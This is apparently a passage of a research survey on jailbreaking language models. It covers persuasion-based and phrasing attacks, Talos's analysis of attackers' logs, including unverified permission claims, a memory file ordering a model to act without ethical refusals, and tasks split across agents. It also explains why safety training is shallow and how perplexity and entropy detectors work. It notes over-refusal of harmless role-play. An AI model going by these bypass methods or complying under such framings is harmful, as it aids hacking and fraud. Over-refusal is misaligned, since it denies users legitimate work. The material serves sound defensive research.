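Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on how people influence one another. Cialdini co-wrote the paper with researchers at the Wharton School. The team asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each with reasoning on, how to make six regulated substances.

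For each principle, the researchers wrote two prompts of similar length, tone and context, but used the principle in only one. They ran each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt 500 times, or 126,000 conversations in total. A language model then judged whether each answer was a refusal, a partial answer or a full one, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people (correlation about 0.73).

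Across all the conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What the persuasive version used | Control (%) | Persuasive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A recognised expert as the person asking | 25 | 35 |
| Commitment | The model's earlier answer to a milder request | 47 | 83 |
| Liking | Praise | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 24 | 31 |
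| Scarcity | A deadline | 54 | 63 |
| Social proof | The example of other people | 57 | 76 |
| Unity | A family tie with the person asking | 23 | 45 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the principles, because the effect depended heavily on how they turned each principle into a prompt.

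Compliance in the control column ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than the effect of any single principle, even though the models and substances were the same in every row. The control for commitment was the bare question. The scarcity control presented the request as a message to a piece of software, and the social proof control mentioned that university courses cover the subject. Such details may have mattered more than the persuasion, although the experiment was not set up to compare them. Several controls scored well below the bare question, so some of the scenes the researchers invented seem to have made the models more cautious.

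The choice of substances limits how far the results apply. After a pilot, Meincke and colleagues kept only substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Persuasion had a good chance of making a difference in these borderline cases, but the experiment cannot show whether it would work on a request that a model always refuses. All three models were also the lighter versions in their model families, and stronger models have since surpassed them.

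The group's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), found a larger effect on GPT-4o mini, whose compliance rose from about 33% to 72%. That model did not reason before answering, and the study included an easier request, to insult the user. In the newer experiments, the models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. Praise still raised compliance by 7 points, so recognising the tactic evidently did not always stop it from working.

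Another AI model can also do the persuading, over a whole conversation. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, the researchers first put their harmful requests to the target models directly. DeepSeek-V3 gave answers with the maximum harm score most often, but only 4.28% of the time. When the researchers used a non-reasoning model as the persuader, only four of 900 answers reached that score. The jailbreaks in their main experiments therefore depended on both the conversation and the ability of the reasoning models conducting it.

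### Claims of permission in attackers' own logs

An experiment can show that a framing works without showing that criminals use it. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, published an analysis of prompt histories and other files from people using AI for hacking, fraud and vulnerability research. The files came from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had accidentally exposed the files online.

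In most of the prompts Talos examined, the user said something like "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied. Talos found no elaborate encoding or technical tricks. Claims to own the equipment were among the most common and often worked without proof. Users also described their work as a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise hacking on systems built for the purpose, or as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some wrote the claim into the tool's permanent memory so that it applied to every later session.

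In one case, a man running a bulk-mail operation asked a model whether his plan was legal. The model replied that the recipients had never signed up for his service and that the messages were close to phishing. After he said that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site, the model's next reply dropped the objection and offered an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies. He had added only one unverified sentence, and Talos found other material in the logs that contradicted it.

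The claims did not always work. One model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. Another required a link to the bug bounty programme or a document setting out the scope of the work. A user building tools to overwhelm websites with traffic met growing resistance, but the model had already supplied the basic software. Another user got past a refusal by switching to a model without safety training.

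Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection. The logs support this for the cases it collected, but they cannot provide a success rate. People who leave their files exposed may not be typical attackers. Models might also have agreed to some of the requests without the claims, which Talos did not test.

### Why such prompts need not look odd

Zhu and colleagues point out that grammar-checking tools can detect misspelled prompts, but synonyms and translated phrasing give these tools much less to detect. The rewordings in *SECA* are even harder to detect, because a perplexity score could not have distinguished them from the original exam questions. The persuasive prompts in the Wharton experiments differed from their controls by a detail such as who was asking. A check that flagged the persuasive prompts but passed the controls would have to treat a family tie or a compliment as suspicious.

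Rewording the prompt may not expose the framing either. If a request includes a claim of permission, a faithful paraphrase will include it too, so the model may well give the same answer to every version. Dropping the claim would be more likely to change the answer, but it would also change the request's meaning.

Some framings stand out, such as one of the memory files Talos recovered, which declared every target approved in advance and told the model to act without ethical refusals. Few ordinary users would write that. But plain claims of permission also come from people who have it. Talos describes a researcher whose instructions listed the systems that a bug bounty programme allowed him to test, those it excluded and the payment for each class of flaw. The model cooperated, and the work appeared to be legitimate. An attacker could write equally coherent instructions about someone else's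 systems. The truth of the claim depends on facts outside the text, so asking for documents, as some models did, is a more useful check than judging the wording.

An attacker can also omit the details that would reveal a request's purpose. Talos found users who spread a risky job over several sessions, and a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus that divided its campaigns among more than a dozen AI agents. Each agent received a narrow task in neutral language, and none had the full objective. Talos saw little or no sign of refusals. Even a perfectly accurate check of each prompt's meaning would have found only a routine technical request.

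## Why can wording override training, and why do some attacks break when reworded?

A model may refuse a plain request for help with embezzlement, then comply when the user presents it as a scene for a novel. The user wants the same information both times, so this is a failure of *invariance*, in which the output depends on something that should make no difference. Researchers have looked for the cause in the aims and coverage of safety training, in the opening words of the answer, and in signals inside the model. Their findings also matter for detection, because many checks assume that an attack will stop working when its wording changes.

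### Conflicting aims and gaps in safety training

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue that an attacker can set these aims against each other, which they call *competing objectives*. In one of their attacks, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with an eager phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and after that opening a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

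They tried this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. The attack succeeded on 22% of the requests, compared with 3% when they sent the requests alone. Changing the required opening to "Hello!" lowered the rate to 6%. A second attack, which banned the usual phrases of refusal, succeeded on 25%, but it never worked with its rules reversed. The samples are small (22% is seven requests), but the results suggest that the attacks worked because of what the instructions meant, not merely because they added text.

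The other explanation is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it could not follow the encoded text. But role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the more capable model was more vulnerable to some attacks and less vulnerable to others.

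Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, but at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 requests. It also refused a harmless question in the same role-play format, so it had apparently learned to refuse the format itself.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of these commercial models, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect. Later researchers still treat them as hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist individually.

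### The first words of the answer

A more specific weakness comes from how refusals begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96% of its answers started with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the base version of the model, which had received no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers for it with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already finish a refusal, so safety training needed only to teach it to start one.

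Training seems to have done little more than that. Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models' next-token probabilities at each position in a set of harmful answers. The two models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterward. The chat model produced harmful content 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given the first 40. This helps explain why GCG, the automated suffix search, can succeed by targeting only the opening of a compliant answer.

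A possible reason for this shallowness is that training raises the scores of a refusal's first words more than those of later words. For each token in an example refusal, training raises the score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token. If a base model gives the first word a probability of 0.02 and a later word 0.95, the increases are proportional to 0.98 and 0.05. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a general version of this result for models that are nearly certain of the later tokens. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but were nearer to 0.5 than to 1, so the theorem describes only a tendency in real models.

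If shallow training causes the weakness, deeper training should reduce it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When the attacker supplied the first five tokens of the answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate of GCG attacks fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern when models were trained in stages. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe tokens deep in the answer (positions 20 to 100) rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models also resisted supplied openings better.

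The GCG figures suggest that shallow training is only part of the cause, although the extra training may not have gone deep enough. Lyu and colleagues add that a model can switch to a harmful answer even after a long stretch of refusal. They think the underlying problem is the model's tendency to continue whatever it has most recently begun, at any point in the answer.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as newer models often do. The reasoning seldom changed whether a model refused, even though it could give the model time to recognise a disguised request. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would eventually refuse from its internal state at the first reasoning token, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Once a fifth of the reasoning was complete, different continuations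 nearly always led to the same decision. Turning the reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts.

Ri and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, but did not compare disguised requests with plain ones. Their results show that these models commit early, but not that this is why attacks succeed. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several reasoning models with partial safety training, the internal signs of refusal dropped sharply at the last few tokens of the reasoning. The two findings are compatible, since an outcome can be predictable early even if the signal that would have prevented it fades later.

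*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes shallow safety training as a known feature of current models and tries to avoid it by training a model to assess the request in writing before answering. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

### How an attack weakens the signals for refusal

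A model's layers update the numbers in each token's embedding in turn. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) averages these numbers over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracts:

refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Adding this difference to the internal numbers of open chat models made them refuse harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. The position of a model's internal numbers along the refusal direction therefore roughly measures how close the model is to refusing.

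The same study examined one adversarial suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. Across 128 harmful requests, random suffixes of the same length left the refusal signal high, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. The researchers traced this change to the model's attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. The eight heads that contributed most to refusal normally drew on the harmful request, but with the adversarial suffix they drew on the suffix instead.

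One suffix on one small model is weak evidence, but Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found the same pattern in a much larger test in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests. When they took successful attacks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the marker tokens that separate the user's message from the answer, the attacks almost always failed. Blocking it also stopped most attacks when the researchers had already supplied the start of a compliant answer, so the suffix must do more than get the model to begin with a compliant word.

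Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate the model's attention more strongly (rank correlation 0.55). To test whether this dominance helped cause the attacks' success, Ben-Tov and colleagues scaled down the 1% of contributions from the user's text that had the highest attention scores. On a set of difficult attacks, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B, to 16% on a small Qwen model and to 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by about 2 points or less. This is better evidence of a causal role than the correlation, but it covers only GCG and fairly small models.

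Phrasing attacks seem to affect the internal signals in more varied ways. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, separated the signal that a request is harmful from the signal to refuse it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a role-play attack left the harm signal high but lowered the refusal signal. Requests hidden in code lowered both. PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another, lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. All the PAIR prompts in this analysis had succeeded, so a refusal signal in the prompt evidently doesn't always produce a refusal.

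In the role-play and PAIR attacks, both signals became strong once the model was writing the harmful answer, but by then it had already committed to it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that internal recognition of harm grew as an answer went on, although it showed clearly only when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn.

Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the harm and refusal signals rose together, both in the prompt and during the answer. On two models, average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its previous level. This is consistent with their explanation, but the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so linking the signals may not explain the whole improvement.

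### Training a model to ignore the framing

Developers can also train for invariance directly, without first settling the cause. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of one model. The first copy, the teacher, stays fixed and sees the direct request, which it normally refuses. The second, the student, sees the same request inside a story or role-play and writes an answer. For each token y in that answer, the method computes

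log P(y | disguised request, answer so far) − log P(y | direct request, answer so far)

using the student for the first term and the teacher for the second. Suppose the student begins with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 0.6, but the teacher gives that word only 0.001. The difference is 6.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the student begins with "Sorry" at 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the difference is −2.2, and training makes it more likely. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own current answers. An older method trains it to copy refusals that the teacher wrote in advance.

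The training data contained only 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised PAIR version. Before training, the disguised versions of 100 new requests succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. After on-policy training, the rate was 0% on two models and 1% on the third. The older method did almost as well.

Han and colleagues then ran a harder test. They trained a separate attacking model against each version of each target and gave it up to 40 attempts per request. The table shows the percentage of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, and scores on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and precise instructions (IFEval).

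| Model | Consistency training | Attack success | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | Older method | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| | On-policy | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | Older method | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | On-policy | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
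| | Older method | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| | On-policy | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

The attack results are impressive, but the models lost more ability than "minimal" suggests. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on science and 22 on mathematics, and all three models became worse at following instructions. The losses from on-policy training look small mainly in comparison with the older method, which nearly destroyed gpt-oss-20b's abilities. The paper is also inconsistent about how well the older method resisted attack. The rates in the table average about 10%, while the main text gives 5% and the abstract implies 13%.

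The success of this training shows that the models could already refuse these requests, since the only teacher was a copy of the same model. They had failed to refuse when the requests were disguised, and 100 examples were enough to extend refusal to new requests and new disguises. This fits mismatched generalisation well, but it is also compatible with the other explanations, because the training may have deepened the refusals or strengthened the internal signals, and the experiment measured neither.

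It also doesn't show that the models learned to recognise the intent behind a story. All the static attacks were role-plays or scenarios, with no suffixes or encoded requests, so a model that refused every story would have scored just as well. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model refuses to write a film scene in which a scammer tries to trick a victim, though a screenwriter might reasonably want that scene. Claude v1.3 refused a harmless role-play, which shows that excessive refusal is a realistic concern.

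### Why changing the wording might break an attack

GCG's search doesn't favour strings that would still work after a small change, and very few possible strings work at all, so a random change will probably produce one that doesn't. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens, the attack needs all of them, and an edit has a 10% chance of changing each token. The chance that the attack still works is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the attack still works with one token changed, the chance rises to 39%.

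The same edit would leave the meaning of most harmless prompts largely intact, so their answers should change less. The resulting *fragility premise* is that small changes disrupt attacks more often than they disrupt ordinary requests. SmoothLLM, a defence that answers several altered copies of a prompt, is based on a formal version of this premise, and JailGuard also relies on the premise.

The internal evidence makes the premise plausible for suffixes, since random strings do not capture a model's attention as optimised ones do. But the edit has to change the suffix itself. The strongest suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues found were each tuned to a single request, yet they worked on 20% to 60% of the harmful requests tried, so rewording only the request could easily leave such an attack intact. Encoded requests break for a different reason, because changing a few characters garbles the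 message and the model may fail to understand it rather than refuse it.

The premise has much less force when the effect lies in the meaning. Let m(x) stand for the meaning of a prompt x, and suppose the model's output depends only on that meaning. A faithful paraphrase x′ has the same meaning, so

output(x′) = g(m(x′)) = g(m(x)) = output(x)

where g is whatever the model does with the meaning. A model that ignored wording perfectly would give a phrasing attack the same answer every time. Making models less sensitive to synonyms and typos is desirable in itself, but it could make these attacks harder to expose by paraphrasing.

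Consistency training teaches the model a different kind of invariance, which is to give the same answer to a direct request and to a film scene built around it, even though the two texts differ in meaning. To get the same effect by editing prompts, a defender would have to judge which parts are only framing.

Evidence from phrasing attacks supports this distinction. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), harmful requests reworded to look harmless succeeded 70% of the time on both models, while GCG was ineffective on both. In Han and colleagues' test of untrained models, the attacker found at least one working prompt for 94% to 100% of the requests, so working phrasings must be fairly common. But a single prepared disguise worked only about a third of the time, so not every phrasing attack is robust.

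Fluent attacks can also be fragile. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attack text fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The new prompts described ordinary personality traits, such as conscientiousness. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written prompts into less conspicuous attacks, dropped from 54% to as low as 2%.

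But changing the context often helped the attacker. Giving Llama-2-7B a conscientious personality raised the success rate of LAA, an attack guided by the model's token probabilities, from 2% to 58%. Park and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model and attack, and at least one personality increased success in 18 of them, even though plain harmful requests never succeeded under any personality. The model's position along a refusal direction strongly predicted which attacks would work. Editing a prompt can therefore move a model towards compliance as well as away from it, so a defender who does this may occasionally turn a failed attack into a successful one.

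## Can an attack be detected because its text is improbable?

A defender can also measure how improbable a prompt's text is under a language model, without changing the prompt. This takes one run of a model, which can be much smaller than the one under attack. The first such checks for chat models appeared in 2023, soon after GCG, and they caught nearly all of its gibberish suffixes. Later detectors also look for fluent suffixes by tracking how a model's uncertainty changes from token to token.

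### Calculating perplexity

Most of these checks start from the *surprise* of each token, −ln p, where p is the token's probability given the text before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

perplexity = exp[(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ∕ n]

where sᵢ is the surprise of token i and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives the words of a short film review these invented probabilities.

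| Token | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| film | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| was | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| dull | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average surprise is 2.88, so the perplexity is about 18, the same as if the model were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens at every step. If the publicist adds the word "lantern" and the model gives it a probability of 0.00001, the average surprise rises to 4.61 and the perplexity to 100.

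A text's perplexity depends on the language model used to score it, because models assign different probabilities and may split the text into different tokens. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) criticises perplexity filters, arguing that scores from different language models are not comparable and are hard to interpret. A threshold that works with one model has to be reset for another.

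### How a long prompt hides a suffix

Because perplexity is based on an average, ordinary text can dilute a strange suffix. Suppose a prompt of 475 tokens has an average surprise of 3, which gives a perplexity of about 20. An attacker adds a suffix of 25 tokens with an average surprise of 9. The new average is

(475 × 3 + 25 × 9) ∕ 500 = 3.3

so the perplexity of the whole prompt rises only to about 27, which is unremarkable. After a request of 15 tokens, the same suffix would have produced a perplexity of about 850.

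*Windowed perplexity* avoids most of this dilution. The program divides the prompt into short stretches, calculates the perplexity of each, and uses the highest. A window that covered only the suffix would score about 8,100. But a window may include part of the suffix and part of the request, which lowers the score. Harmless text is also more likely to cross the threshold, since one odd phrase in a long document is enough.

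### The filters of 2023

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whole-prompt and windowed perplexity filters on five open chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so that none would trigger the filter without a suffix. For the windowed filter, they took the highest score of any 10-token stretch. When they added GCG suffixes, at most 1% of the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none passed the windowed one. The whole-prompt filter did well partly because the requests were short.

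The filters also flagged some harmless prompts. On instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%. With one model, Guanaco, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to block, and suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence instead. But when they tuned suffixes for low perplexity, the windowed filter caught some that the whole-prompt filter missed.

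*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts from GCG and about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000. All scored above 200 except some that still ended in the row of exclamation marks the search starts with. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

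Many of these harmless prompts were very short, so they had few predictable tokens to bring the average down. Foreign words, mathematics, code and misspellings raised the scores further. GPT-2 could not produce a score for some one-word replies, such as "yes" and "continue". These replies make sense in a conversation, but GPT-2 received them without the earlier messages.

Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They scored it with F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight and equals 5PR ∕ (4P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A perplexity threshold of 400 scored 83.3%, a threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2%, and the classifier scored 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set. Its F2 on those attacks was 99.1%, so it must have flagged almost none of the harmless prompts. However, it missed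 all 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand.

The GCG result is impressive, but the test was easier than detection in real use would be. All the suffixes came from one search with the same starting length and were appended to requests from one collection. The classifier could therefore learn which combinations of length and perplexity this search tends to produce. The same suffix at the end of a long document would give a different combination, as the dilution example shows.

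Similar filters are still available. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a set of safety tools, describes one that uses a version of GPT-2 to score the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words. At a threshold of 1,845.65, it caught 49 of 50 GCG attacks and flagged 0.04% of harmless prompts. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so catching 49 of them was guaranteed. The low false positive rate is more informative, although NVIDIA warns that it will be significantly higher for code and languages other than English.

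A second check in the same software divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, which come from long, predictable text. It is therefore better suited to detecting elaborate handwritten jailbreaks than gibberish. At the default threshold, it caught 31% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of other prompts. NVIDIA found that many of the wrongly flagged prompts resembled a developer's standing instructions, which also tend to be long and fluent.

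Other work confirms that perplexity filters can mistake harmless text for an attack. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a perplexity filter judged 88% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 98% for the guard model LlamaGuard. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that web addresses can cause false positives, and an AI agent that reads web pages will encounter such addresses constantly.

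### Finding the improbable tokens

A detector that labels individual tokens can avoid choosing a window size. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, assume that each token has one of two sources. An ordinary token comes from a language model's predictions, and an adversarial token comes from a random draw in which every printable token is equally likely. The program looks for the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

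cost = surprise of each token under its chosen source + λ × number of switches between sources + μ × number of adversarial tokens

The λ term makes the program less likely to label scattered tokens as adversarial, since an attack usually occupies a continuous stretch of text. The μ term raises or lowers the program's overall tendency to label tokens as adversarial.

Suppose there are 50,000 printable tokens, so every token has a surprise of ln 50,000, or 10.8, under the random draw. A rare word in an ordinary sentence has a surprise of 14 under the language model. Labelling it adversarial lowers the first part of the cost by 3.2, but it adds two switches, one on each side of the word. At the default λ of 20, those cost 40, so the program leaves the word alone. Ten such tokens at the end of a prompt would lower the cost by 32 and add only one switch, so the program would flag them. (The example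 ignores μ.)

Hu and colleagues tested this on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 plain ones. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, which runs on an ordinary processor, sorted all 214 correctly. It also located the suffixes fairly accurately, with an F1 of 0.94 for individual tokens, and Llama-2 models located them almost perfectly. However, the researchers chose the settings that gave each model its best score, and they describe no separate test set.

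A second version of the detector gives a probability instead of a yes or no. It assigned a plain request to rob a charity a 0.99997 probability of containing no adversarial string. After the researchers added a suffix, the probability fell to about 10⁻²⁷. These figures are only as reliable as the assumption that all text comes from either the language model or a random draw of tokens. Misspelled sentences and code come from neither, and the test included no harmless prompts of that kind. The assumption also limits what the detector can find. If the tokens of a fluent suffix have a surprise of 5, they fit the language model better than the random draw, and the detector will not flag them however long the suffix is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on attacks having high perplexity.

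### Following the model's uncertainty

In a fluent suffix, no single token may be improbable enough to stand out. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look instead for a small change that persists over many tokens. Their detector, CPD Online, follows the *entropy* of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

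where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain what comes next, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 6.9 if a thousand are. Surprise depends on the token that actually appears, while entropy depends only on how widely the model has spread its predictions. A suffix can consist of quite predictable tokens and still keep leading to points where many continuations are plausible. Such points also suit an attacker, who can choose among more tokens without making the text less fluent.

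Some models and some kinds of text have higher entropy than others, so the detector needs a baseline. It uses the median entropy of the tokens in the system prompt, which stays the same for every user. To measure the normal spread, it takes the median distance between each token's entropy and the baseline, then multiplies it by 1.4826, a standard factor that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation. Medians are useful here because a few extreme tokens hardly affect them.

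The program then standardises the entropy of each token in the user's message:

Z = (entropy − baseline) ∕ spread

Suppose the system prompt has five tokens, with entropies of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0. The median is 2.0, and the distances from it are 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2.0. The median of these distances is 0.5, so the spread is about 0.74. A user token with an entropy of 2.9 has a Z of about 1.2.

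Finally, the program keeps a running sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting changes in a continuous process:

W = max(0, previous W + Z − k)

The sum W starts at 0 and cannot become negative. It grows only when Z exceeds the baseline by more than a constant k, called the slack. An alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold. The table covers six tokens, with k = 0 and a threshold of 3.

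| Token | Z | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The alarm comes at token 6. To estimate where the suffix began, the program goes back to the last token at which W was 0, token 2, and picks the next one, token 3, although the entropies only became clearly higher at token 4. None of the six values is extreme, and a detector that looked for a single Z above 1.5 would have found nothing. With k = 0.5, W would have reached only 2.0, too low for an alarm.

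Real thresholds are much higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use a threshold of 43.9 in a plot for LLaMA-2-7B on their conference poster. At an average Z of 1.5, the sum would need 30 tokens to reach it. The poster shows the sum rising abruptly after a GCG suffix begins and more gradually after a fluent one, so a short fluent suffix might end before the sum reaches the threshold. Random fluctuations also have more time to add up in a very long harmless prompt.

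The detector needs the model's next-token probabilities, which the model calculates anyway, so it adds little computation for the company running the model. Outsiders cannot use it with a commercial system that returns only text.

### A test in which perplexity could not help

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request with a suffix from one of five automated methods. Only one of the five, GCG, ignores fluency in its standard form. AutoDAN, for example, writes a suffix from left to right and balances its effect against its readability. (This is not the prompt-evolving AutoDAN mentioned earlier, although a variant of that method, AutoDAN-HGA, was also in the test.)

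Half of the 1,012 harmless prompts came from a set of questions in many languages and half from a set of general instructions. For each of six open chat models, the researchers measured the perplexity of the attacks from three of the fluent methods, then chose harmless prompts with the same distribution of scores. The table compares whole-prompt perplexity, windowed perplexity with the best window size for each model, and CPD Online with k = 0.

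| Model | Perplexity, AUROC | Windowed, AUROC | CPD Online, AUROC | Windowed, F1 | CPD Online, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

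The gap between 0.88 and 0.46 on LLaMA-2-7B is large, but the harmless prompts were chosen in a way that guaranteed whole-prompt perplexity would do no better than chance. It would probably do better on ordinary traffic. Windowed perplexity is the fairer comparison, and the advantage over it ranges from large on the LLaMA models to none on Vicuna-7B. Half of the prompts were attacks, so a check that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 score of 0.67.

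On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that set off CPD Online were attacks in which the alarm came only inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were harmless prompts. The alarm never went off during the harmful request, which suggests that CPD Online was responding to the suffix rather than the topic. With windowed perplexity, only 17% to 46% of the alarms came only inside the suffix, depending on the window size. However, the researchers did not measure how close the detector's estimate of where the suffix began was to the true starting point.

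Together with the F1 of 0.82, these figures imply that the detector caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts. In a smaller test, it caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. When the researchers replaced the harmless prompts with ones of about three times the attacks' perplexity and chose new thresholds, the detector's false positive rate fell to 18%, while windowed perplexity flagged 99% of the harmless prompts. CPD Online therefore handles unusual harmless text much better than windowed perplexity does, but its false positive rate is still too high for a public service, which could not block a fifth of its users' requests.

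The running sum seems to contribute more to detection than entropy does. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same sum to the surprise of each token on LLaMA-2-7B, the F1 was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy. When they instead judged each prompt by its single highest value, surprise scored 0.73 and entropy 0.70. They kept entropy because it lets them take the baseline from the system prompt.

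### Attacks left out of the tuning

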